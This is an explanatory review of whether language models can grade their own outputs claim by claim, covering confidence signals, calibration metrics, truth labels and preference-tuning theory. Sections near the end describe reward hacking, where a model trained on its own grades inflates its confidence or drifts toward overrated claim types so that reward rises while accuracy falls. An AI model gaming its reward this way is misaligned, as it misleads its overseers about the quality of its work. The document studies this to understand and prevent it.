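# Whether language models are calibrated well enough, claim by claim, to grade their own outputs

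## What it means to be calibrated about a single claim

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The text reads smoothly whether or not it is true. False statements in it are called hallucinations, and they are rarely recognizable from their wording.

Checking every statement against outside sources is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to use the model's own numerical confidence in what it has just written as a guide. A model is calibrated if 80% of the statements it gives confidence 0.8 are true, and likewise at every other level. The idea is much older than language models. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts of the weather.

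For a question with a one-word answer the test is simple to set up. Longer answers are messier. Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of the physicist Marie Curie and gets this:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and became the first woman to join the French Academy of Sciences. She also won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She died in Paris.

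The text makes five claims. A claim (or atomic claim) is one self-contained factual statement that a reader can check separately from the others. The claims about Warsaw and the two Nobel prizes are true. The other two are false, because the Academy rejected Curie's candidacy in 1911 and she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps.

A single confidence score of 0.6 for the whole text exactly matches the share of true claims, but it doesn't show which two are false. Scoring each claim and then averaging loses the same information. A grader that gives the three true claims 0.9 each, the Academy claim 0.2 and the Paris claim 0.1 has an average of 0.6. A grader that gives the true claims 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the Academy claim 1.0 and the Paris claim 0.9 also averages 0.6, even though it scores both false claims higher than every true one.

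It therefore matters whether a score applies to the response, the sentence or the claim. Even a sentence is often too coarse a unit, because it can be half true, like the one about the physics prize and the Academy. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break ChatGPT's biographies into individual facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines calibration at the level of individual claims. A model is calibrated at this level if, among all claims to which it assigns confidence p, a fraction p are true. Response-level calibration instead compares one score for the whole answer with the share of its claims that are true. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within an answer, and models do look better calibrated by response than by claim. At either level, calibration is a property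 of a large set of claims, so no single claim can prove a confidence of 0.9 right or wrong.

### Four ways to get a number

For the claim that Curie died in Paris, the most direct signal of the model's confidence is token probability, because the model computed it while writing. Scoring the claim requires matching it to the words that express it, here "died in Paris", and multiplying their probabilities. With invented values of 0.5 for "died", 0.9 for "in" and 0.6 for "Paris", the product is 0.27. Long claims get small products, so a common variant takes the geometric mean, here about 0.65.

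Neither figure measures only the model's confidence in the claim. As Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, a word's probability can also be low because the text could have turned to another topic, or because a synonym would have done as well. "Died" may have got only 0.5 because a sentence about Curie's daughters was just as likely. Their correction, claim-conditioned probability, keeps only the alternatives that bear on the claim. Suppose the candidates after "died in" were "Paris" at 0.60, "1934" at 0.25 and "Passy", the right answer, at 0.15. A separate model that detects entailment and contradiction classifies "1934" as neither implying nor contradicting "Paris", so it is excluded. The corrected probability of "Paris" is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. The word "in" counts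 as 1, and so does "died" if all its alternatives belonged to other topics.

Even the corrected figure measures how predictable the words were, not whether the claim is true. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that assigned high probability to the tokens when it dated Google's introduction of Android to June 2007. The correct month was November. Matching claims to words is also less straightforward in practice than in the Curie example. *DECK* (2026) lists how to assign a confidence when different passages express the same claim as an open problem.

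P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model whether a claim is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered it the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it gave to "True". *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* adapts this method to long texts by presenting one extracted claim at a time, with or without its topic. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.85 for the claim that Marie Curie died in Paris, its confidence in that claim is 0.85. The method requires a second pass through the model and, like token probability, access to the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services generally do not provide.

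Sampling consistency needs only the model's text output. The same model writes the biography many more times, and the confidence is the share of new versions that support the claim. Suppose that, of 20 new biographies, 9 say Curie died in Paris, 3 name the sanatorium and 8 leave out where she died. Counting all 20 gives a confidence of 9/20 = 0.45, while leaving out the 8 that don't mention the place of death gives 9/12 = 0.75. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the probability that each new response entails the claim.

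If a model makes the same mistake every time, this test gives that mistake the highest score. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models about a hundred trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each question. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of the nine cases where DeepSeek Flash was wrong, and in two of the eight cases where Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong.

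Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. The answer can be a number, such as 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is read as 0.9, or a phrase. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) maps phrases onto 14 levels of decisiveness. Anyone with a chat window can get this signal, but it changes with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning or the answers being rated, the confidence scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

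The confidences given so far for the Paris claim range from 0.27 to 0.9. These values are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Saying that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without naming the confidence signal.

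### Right on average, or in the right order

We can show how the usual metrics work by adding five claims from a second invented biography, this one about the physicist Lise Meitner, and giving all ten claims a verbalized confidence.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Curie grew up in Warsaw | 0.9 | yes |
| Curie shared the 1903 physics prize | 0.9 | yes |
| Curie won the 1911 chemistry prize | 0.9 | yes |
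| Curie died in Paris | 0.9 | no |
| Meitner grew up in Vienna | 0.6 | yes |
| Meitner moved to Berlin in 1907 | 0.6 | yes |
| Meitner shared Otto Hahn's Nobel Prize | 0.6 | no |
| Element 109 bears Meitner's name | 0.2 | yes |
| Curie was the first woman in the Academy | 0.2 | no |
| Meitner died in Stockholm | 0.2 | no |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts claims into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

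ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins b

In the top bin, the confidence is 0.9 and three of four claims are true, a gap of 0.15. In the middle bin, the confidence is 0.6 and two of three are true, a gap of 0.067. In the bottom bin, the confidence is 0.2 and one of three is true, a gap of 0.133. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten claims gives 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.12. Perfect calibration would give 0. This example has only three confidence levels, so each gets its own bin. With real data, someone has to choose the bins, and the result depends on that choice.

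The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − z)²

A true claim at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and the false one about Paris adds 0.81. The total is 2.24, so the score is 0.224, where lower is better.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim has higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The pairs in which the true claim has higher confidence, plus half the ties, total 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5/24, or about 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration, and a model can be perfect at either one and poor at the other.

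Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that answers "0.7" to everything and is right 70% of the time. All its claims fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. Every pair of a true and a false claim is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless as a grader, because it gives every claim the same mark. On the ten claims above, a constant 0.6 would also have an ECE of 0, better than the 0.12 of a model that gave most of the false claims lower scores. The Brier score correctly ranks that model ahead, but only narrowly, at 0.224 against 0.24 for the constant.

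Halving every confidence in the table produces the opposite failure. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.30. This fault is mild because anyone with a set of labelled claims can work out the correction and apply it, whereas no rescaling can produce a ranking when every claim has the same confidence.

### Where the truth labels come from

All these metrics need a truth label for every claim. An external label is a judgment from outside the model, whether from a person, retrieved evidence, an image annotation or an answer key. Studies of long answers need thousands of labels and mostly produce them by machine.

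FActScore set the pattern for checking text fact by fact. Min and colleagues asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, and other freelancers marked every fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score is the share of facts that are supported, which for the Curie biography would be 3/5. Because this was expensive, at about $4 a biography, they also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and has a language model judge the fact against them.

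The reported error of below 2% for FActScore's automatic version is the gap between the automatic score and the human score for a whole system. A claim wrongly labeled "supported" and another wrongly labeled "unsupported" cancel out in that average, but both count as errors when each claim's label is compared with that claim's confidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* cites the 2% in support of its own labels, but its hand check of 30 samples found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes badly split claims as well as wrong verdicts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) objects that some errors come from the source, because a single Wikipedia page covers too little and true facts end up labeled unsupported. FActScore's human annotators made the same mistake when they rejected the fact that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper Românul, which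 appears on the newspaper's page but not on his.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces a metric that extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and checks each against up to ten Google Search results. The metric is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5. It labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported". When human annotators judged 320 claims against the search results, 55% were supported, 2.8% were contradicted, and the rest were inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so the label mostly means that ten search snippets did not settle the claim. A calibration study that treats "unsupported" as "false" will therefore count some true claims as errors. The verdicts also depend on the judge and the evidence source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More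 Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more factual and found that changing the evidence source or the judging model moved the scores more than any of the five methods did.

Automatic judges can also be too lenient. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge for FActScore, most of its errors were labeling unsupported facts as "supported". Human labels are an imperfect standard too. In the pilot study of *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators agreed with one another on 72% of factuality labels, and VeriScore agreed with them on 69%.

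For models that describe images, the oldest standard method is CHAIR, introduced by Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects from 80 categories and written captions. A program picks out the object words in a model's caption, maps synonyms to the categories, and looks up each object in the image's annotations. In one example, the model's caption mentions a woman, a cell phone and a bench, but the picture has no bench, so one of the three objects is hallucinated and the score is 0.33. *MetaToken* (2024) uses the same lookup to label each object as true or hallucinated, which provides the labels a claim-level study needs. CHAIR does not check colors, counts or actions. The object outlines are also incomplete. MSCOCO marks dining tables but not coffee tables, for example,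 so Rohrbach and colleagues count an object as present if it appears in either the outlines or the human captions.

Label errors can bias a calibration study, because a correct claim made with high confidence looks exactly like overconfidence when it is mislabelled. Suppose a checker finds no evidence that Curie grew up in Warsaw and marks the claim unsupported. In the ten-claim table, that one error raises the ECE from 0.12 to 0.22 and lowers the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.56, though the model hasn't changed. Meyer and colleagues found such errors among 100 biography claims that a second model had checked against Wikipedia. They reviewed by hand the 20 claims labelled "contradicted" and overturned 15.

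### From measuring a model to training it

Researchers can also use labels to change a model. After initial training on a large body of text, a model usually goes through further stages of training, and four methods recur in the experiments on self-grading.

Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts with good responses. It adjusts the model so that those responses become more probable, token by token.

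Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing responses. A reward model learns to predict which response people prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for outputs that differ too much from those of the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference. The preferences don't have to come from people. For example, FLAME, a method that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, ranks responses to factual prompts by the share of their claims that are supported.

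GRPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The scores can come from a simple rule. For example, KnowRL, another method Amatya and colleagues list, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

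Preference tuning trains a model to favor responses that rank or score higher. The model's own confidence is a tempting source for those rankings or scores. A self-grade is that confidence used in place of an external label.

The most modest use of a self-grade is to inform a reader. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) shows an answer with nine claims, one of them wrong. If the doubtful claim is highlighted, a reader can distrust it and keep the rest, look up evidence, or ask someone who knows. Calibration matters a lot for this use, because the grades have to match how often claims with those grades are correct.

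A program can also use self-grades as a filter, deleting every claim graded below some threshold before anyone reads the answer. A filter depends on how well the grades rank claims, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. With the model that always answers "0.7", the filter would either keep every claim or delete every claim. Poor calibration does less harm here, provided there are enough external labels to set the threshold.

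The most ambitious use of a model's self-grades is as the training signal, so that the model learns to write whatever gets a higher grade. Calibration and discrimination both describe a fixed model. During training, a grade can rise because the claims became truer or because the same claims now score higher, so the grades must also stay accurate as training pushes them up. This is difficult even with external labels. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, one reward counted a claim as correct whenever evidence supported it, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained claims unrelated to the prompt. Self-grading adds a further difficulty, because each training step that changes the model's answers can also change how it grades them.

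## What theory predicts about self-grading

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A base model has had no other training. The loss at each position is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training lowers the average loss, which is the cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy favors calibrated probabilities. Suppose a phrase is followed by "Paris" in 70% of the texts that contain it and by "Warsaw" in the other 30%. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point (in natural logarithms). The average loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 at 0.9, because the model then incurs a large loss whenever "Warsaw" follows. The average loss is lowest at 0.7, the actual frequency.

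The same holds for any number of continuations. If p is the distribution of the text and q is the model's distribution, then

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's distribution q is from the text's distribution p, and it reaches 0 only when the two match. Lowering the loss therefore means bringing q closer to p. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) concludes from this that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which use the same loss, both promote calibration if the training data represent the task.

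That condition is demanding because the argument is about how often claims appear in text, not whether they are true. If 70% of the pages that mention a subject repeat a myth about it, a model minimizes its loss by assigning the myth a probability of 0.7.

### From tokens to meanings

Calibration on individual tokens doesn't guarantee calibration on whole claims. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are calibrated word by word but write mostly gibberish.

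In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define calibration for meanings instead. They sample 50 answers to a question directly from the model's probabilities. Then they reduce each answer to its core, usually with another language model, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time among questions with semantic confidence 0.7. Semantic confidence is a form of sampling consistency, applied only to the model's most common answer.

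Next-token training should favor this kind of calibration because a simple adjustment would lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Suppose a model has semantic confidence 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Scaling down every wording of the top answer on each question, until the wordings have a total probability of 0.6, reduces the part of the loss that depends on this total from 0.70 to 0.67. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

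The next step is to assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is a fairly weak assumption, since the model can still be far from the best possible one. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to change the probabilities of its first word, before it has written any of the answer. As soon as the question ends, it therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such running estimates needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. The model doesn't have to know the correct answer, because the estimates are about what it will say. It remains a conjecture that training will find this circuit.

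The theory also predicts where calibration is likely to fail. Reinforcement learning and DPO don't minimize cross-entropy, so the theory doesn't guarantee calibration after them. The mechanism also fails with chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, because the model can't predict its final answer in advance. Finally, the guarantee covers only questions that resemble the training text, so it doesn't apply to TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions.

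More than 650 tests on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions mostly supported this prediction. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. When the same models reasoned step by step about math, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. This worked well for the same models that were well calibrated.

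All of these questions have one short answer. A claim in the middle of a biography is harder because whether the model will name a place of death, and which one, depends partly on the sentences it has written by then, so it may have no good estimate at the start. The theory does not cover verbalized confidence. P(True) is the probability of a single token, so the simpler next-token argument applies to it, but only to the extent that the training text contains similar questions with reliable answers.

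### Why calibrated models still make things up

A perfectly calibrated base model would still write false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Some birthdays appear once in the training text, and many don't appear at all. A model that matches the distribution of text must state birthdays as often as people do, including birthdays that aren't in its training text. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of its statements about those missing birthdays will be false.

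An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing shows how many there will be. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In Kalai and Vempala's version,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

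The proof assumes error-free training text with at most one such fact per document, no prompts, and unseen statements that are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further regularity assumption, one of the supposedly small terms in the bound grows with the size of the corpus until the bound becomes trivial. The proof also doesn't explain errors on facts that appear many times, or on arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

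"Calibration" here means that the model writes a statement about as often as the statement occurs in text. A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for instance by answering from a fixed database and otherwise writing "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, even say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. A self-grade instead measures how likely the model thinks a claim is to be true. A model that declines to give a birthday could still correctly assign a probability of 1/365 to any particular date.

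These unavoidable errors are the easy ones to catch by self-grading. A model that has no idea when someone was born spreads its probability over the year, so the date it writes has a low probability and a second sample will probably give another date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports three attempts by DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday. The first answer could be read as 3 July or 7 March, and the others were 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and a grader could detect this from their disagreement.

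Kalai and colleagues (2025) also explain why models keep guessing even after further training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is better than zero even when p is 1/365. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they select for guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors.

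"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. Under this rule a model benefits from knowing how reliable its answers are, but someone still has to supply the answer key.

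### Is judging easier than writing?

A model can usefully grade itself only if it judges claims better than it writes them. The main theoretical reason to hope for this is a bound that Kalai and colleagues prove between errors in writing claims and errors in judging them.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judging test shows texts that come half from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half from E, with every error equally likely. The language model itself serves as the judge: it accepts a text if its own probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

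writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge accepts an error when the model gives it a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge rejects a valid text when the model gives it a probability at or below the threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model puts on texts above the threshold and the total that the training text puts on them. If δ is small, the two must also put about the same total probability on the remaining texts. The valid texts among these can receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest falls on errors.

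Pretraining tends to keep δ small for the same reason it favors calibration in general. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so if δ is not 0, some rescaling would lower the loss.

Rearranged, the bound limits the judging error to at most about half the writing error. If a model gets 20% of birthdays wrong and δ = 0.02, its judging error is at most (0.20 + 2/364 + 0.02)/2, or about 11%. The 2/364 is the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones for each question, where the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know".

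This is the error rate on randomly chosen falsehoods, but a self-grader has to judge the falsehoods that the model actually writes. A model might write one particular false statement 20% of the time and otherwise be correct. If there are a million possible errors and it accepts only this one, it looks almost perfect on the test, but it accepts every false statement in its own output. The theorem allows this even when δ is 0.

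The advantage of judging also shrinks when there are few possible answers. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, the factor of 2 becomes 2 × (1 − 1/C). With two options the factor is 1, so the bound no longer gives judging an advantage.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a computational argument for the same hope. Finding a model's most probable response can be intractable, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore be able to recognize a good answer that it rarely produces. In their experiments on a range of mostly reasoning tasks, sampling 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step. They also stress that self-training can't create information the model doesn't have. The argument is therefore much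 stronger for proofs than for facts such as birthdays, because more computation can check a proof but can't recover a date that was never in the training text.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setting, a detector sees an endless list of true statements and must eventually decide whether a model's output contains anything false. No detector can do this for most collections of possible worlds, because a statement that hasn't appeared yet might be false or might just come later in the list. If the list also contains false statements labeled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection.

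This is a worst-case result about perfect detection, so it doesn't rule out a grader that is right 90% of the time. Real training text also includes some claims marked as false, in corrections and debunked myths. But the result does identify a lack of labeled falsehoods as the obstacle, and a model doesn't add any new ones by grading itself.

### How preference objectives sharpen probabilities

Preference tuning replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward. In the usual form, training looks for the model π that maximizes

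average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before tuning and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model near the old one. For a single prompt, with r(y) as the reward for response y, this is the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a distribution π* that is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting it turns the sum into a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is smallest, at 0, when its two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π* itself:

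π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. Tuning multiplies the original odds of 1.5 by exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 11.1, so the first answer's probability rises to about 0.92. With β at 0.05, it would rise to about 0.99.

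If the reward gap comes from tone or length, the answer is no more likely to be true than before. Answers that were calibrated at 0.6 now have confidence 0.92 but are still correct 60% of the time. If every preferred answer gets the same boost, the ranking and therefore AUROC don't change, and a simple correction would restore calibration. A boost that differs from claim to claim for reasons unrelated to truth makes the ranking worse too.

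DPO aims at the same optimum. Xie and colleagues note that its loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred response has become relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The probabilities don't have to match any frequency, and widening the gap always lowers the loss. They argue similarly about GRPO, where repeated updates concentrate probability on answers with even a slight advantage. The formula limits this sharpening as long as there is a KL penalty, but the limit moves toward certainty as β shrinks. Measurements of tuned models show such sharpening.

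Huang and colleagues show that when the reward is the model's own log-probability, the optimum is the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 0.1 the power is 11, which turns a 0.6 to 0.4 split into 0.99 to 0.01.

Sharpening can still make the model more accurate. Suppose the 0.6 was calibrated, so that the favored answer is right 60% of the time and the other answer is right 40% of the time. Sampling from the original model gives a correct answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. After sharpening, the model nearly always gives the favored answer and is right almost 60% of the time. Its accuracy has risen by about 8 points, while its confidence in the favored answer has risen by 39.

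### Why a calibrated score can be a bad reward

A model might stay calibrated through all this and still be a poor source of rewards. For example, it might give confidence 0.8 to a large group of claims, half of them about dates and half about places. If 60% of the date claims and all of the place claims are true, then 80% of the claims are true overall, and the score is perfectly calibrated even though it is the same for both kinds of claim.

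If the score is used as a reward, a date and a place each earn 0.8, so the reward doesn't change when the model writes more dates. If the model drifts until it writes only dates, the average reward is still 0.8, but accuracy has fallen to 60%. The average reward from external labels would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 along with accuracy.

A small difference in confidence is enough to turn the drift into a systematic shift toward one kind of claim. Suppose the model gives dates a confidence of 0.81 and places 0.79, so that a bin containing both still has average confidence 0.80 and accuracy 80%. With β at 0.01, the sharpening formula multiplies the odds of writing a date by exp(0.02/0.01), again about 7.4. Dates rise from 50% to 88% of the claims. The average reward rises slightly to 0.808, but accuracy drops to 65%.

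This can happen because calibration is relative to a particular distribution of claims, as the definition Nakkiran and colleagues use makes explicit, and training changes that distribution. Calibrating dates and places separately would give scores of 0.6 and 1.0 and a reward that favors places. But there are also different kinds of dates, such as the births of famous people and of obscure ones, and training can exploit any difference that the calibration averages over.

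The model can also increase its reward more directly, by raising its own confidence. If the same network writes the claims and grades them, an update that moves every grade from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the reward without changing a word of the text. Training has collapsed in this way in experiments with reinforcement learning on confidence. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader prevents this, and the theory of Huang and colleagues assumes such a fixed grader. However, a frozen grader doesn't prevent the drift toward dates, because it continues to give them the same inflated scores.

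### Self-grades as noisy labels

Preference training requires only a label for which of two responses is better, so AUROC can be read as label accuracy. If a random true claim is paired with a random false one and the claim with the higher confidence is labeled as preferred, an AUROC of 0.67 means that a third of the labels are wrong. Xie and colleagues measured average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 for five open models on seven short-answer tasks, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of such pairs would be mislabeled.

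Training can work even with many wrong labels if the errors are random. If a third of the pairs are reversed, the other two thirds still push the model in the right direction, and over many pairs the net push is about a third as strong as with perfect labels.

Averaging claim scores within long answers helps too. If the scores of true claims and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.67 means their centers are about 0.62 standard deviations apart. Given two answers of 20 claims each, one with 16 true claims and one with 12, the better answer then gets the higher average score 65% of the time, provided the errors in the scores are independent. With the same shares of true claims, this rises to 81% for answers of 100 claims and 96% for answers of 400.

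This result depends heavily on the errors in different claims' scores being independent. Suppose a tenth of the variance in the scores comes from an error shared by all claims in an answer, perhaps because the model grades everything about a familiar subject too generously. The figure for 100 claims then drops from 81% to about 60%, and adding more claims can't raise it above about 61%.

Errors that recur across answers are worse still, because more training data reinforces them. If a model overrates dates in every biography, every training batch pushes it toward including dates. Grading by repeated sampling doesn't necessarily help, since a model can repeat the same false belief each time, as DeepSeek Flash sometimes did in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test.

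## Measurements of text models, claim by claim

The first large measurements of self-grading mostly used questions with one checkable answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models, on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school math problems and short programs. Each model judged answers it had just sampled. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, but each example included the correct verdict, an external label. The examples improved AUROC less than they improved calibration.

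Larger models graded better, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers overall. But answers from small models were easier to sort into right and wrong than answers from large ones, whichever model did the grading. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers tend to lie close to its boundary between true and false.

They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before seeing any proposed answer. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, marked them right or wrong, and trained an extra output on the results. On new trivia questions the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.624 for math problems and 0.606 for missing words. Including missing-word questions in the training raised the last figure to 0.853,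 so the predictor needed labels from similar tasks.

P(IK) also measured a question's difficulty more than a particular model's knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's P(IK) was only about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on the ones it got wrong.

These results don't show whether models can reliably grade the claims in long text. A trivia question determines which claim has to be judged and comes with an answer key, while the claims in a biography depend on what the model writes. Kadavath and colleagues also tested some longer outputs, programs and worked math solutions, but marked each as right or wrong as a whole. Showing the model several of its other attempts clearly improved its grading of short answers but helped less with these longer outputs. They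 named calibrated confidence in long answers as a goal for later work.

### Five confidence signals on seven models

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured calibration claim by claim in seven tuned models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered 1,140 LongFact questions on 38 topics, and described things from WildHallu, a collection of 7,917 that people had asked chatbots about. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google Search.

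The study compared five confidence signals. Two are versions of sampling consistency with 20 new answers, one counting every new answer and the other leaving out those that don't mention the claim. Two are P(True), with and without the topic. The last is verbalized confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Llama3-8B's results show the pattern:

| Confidence signal | Biographies: ECE / AUROC | LongFact: ECE / AUROC | WildHallu: ECE / AUROC |
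|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, all answers | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.773 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
| Sampling, silent answers left out | 0.374 / 0.642 | 0.126 / 0.585 | 0.219 / 0.654 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 / 0.745 | 0.143 / 0.698 | 0.192 / 0.793 |
| P(True), with topic | 0.355 / 0.745 | 0.119 / 0.744 | 0.125 / 0.835 |
| Verbalized, 0 to 10 | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.035 / 0.669 | 0.053 / 0.798 |

Sampling with all answers counted was the most reliable signal overall. Its expected calibration error was still around 0.1, while the study gives about 0.01 as typical of a well-calibrated model.

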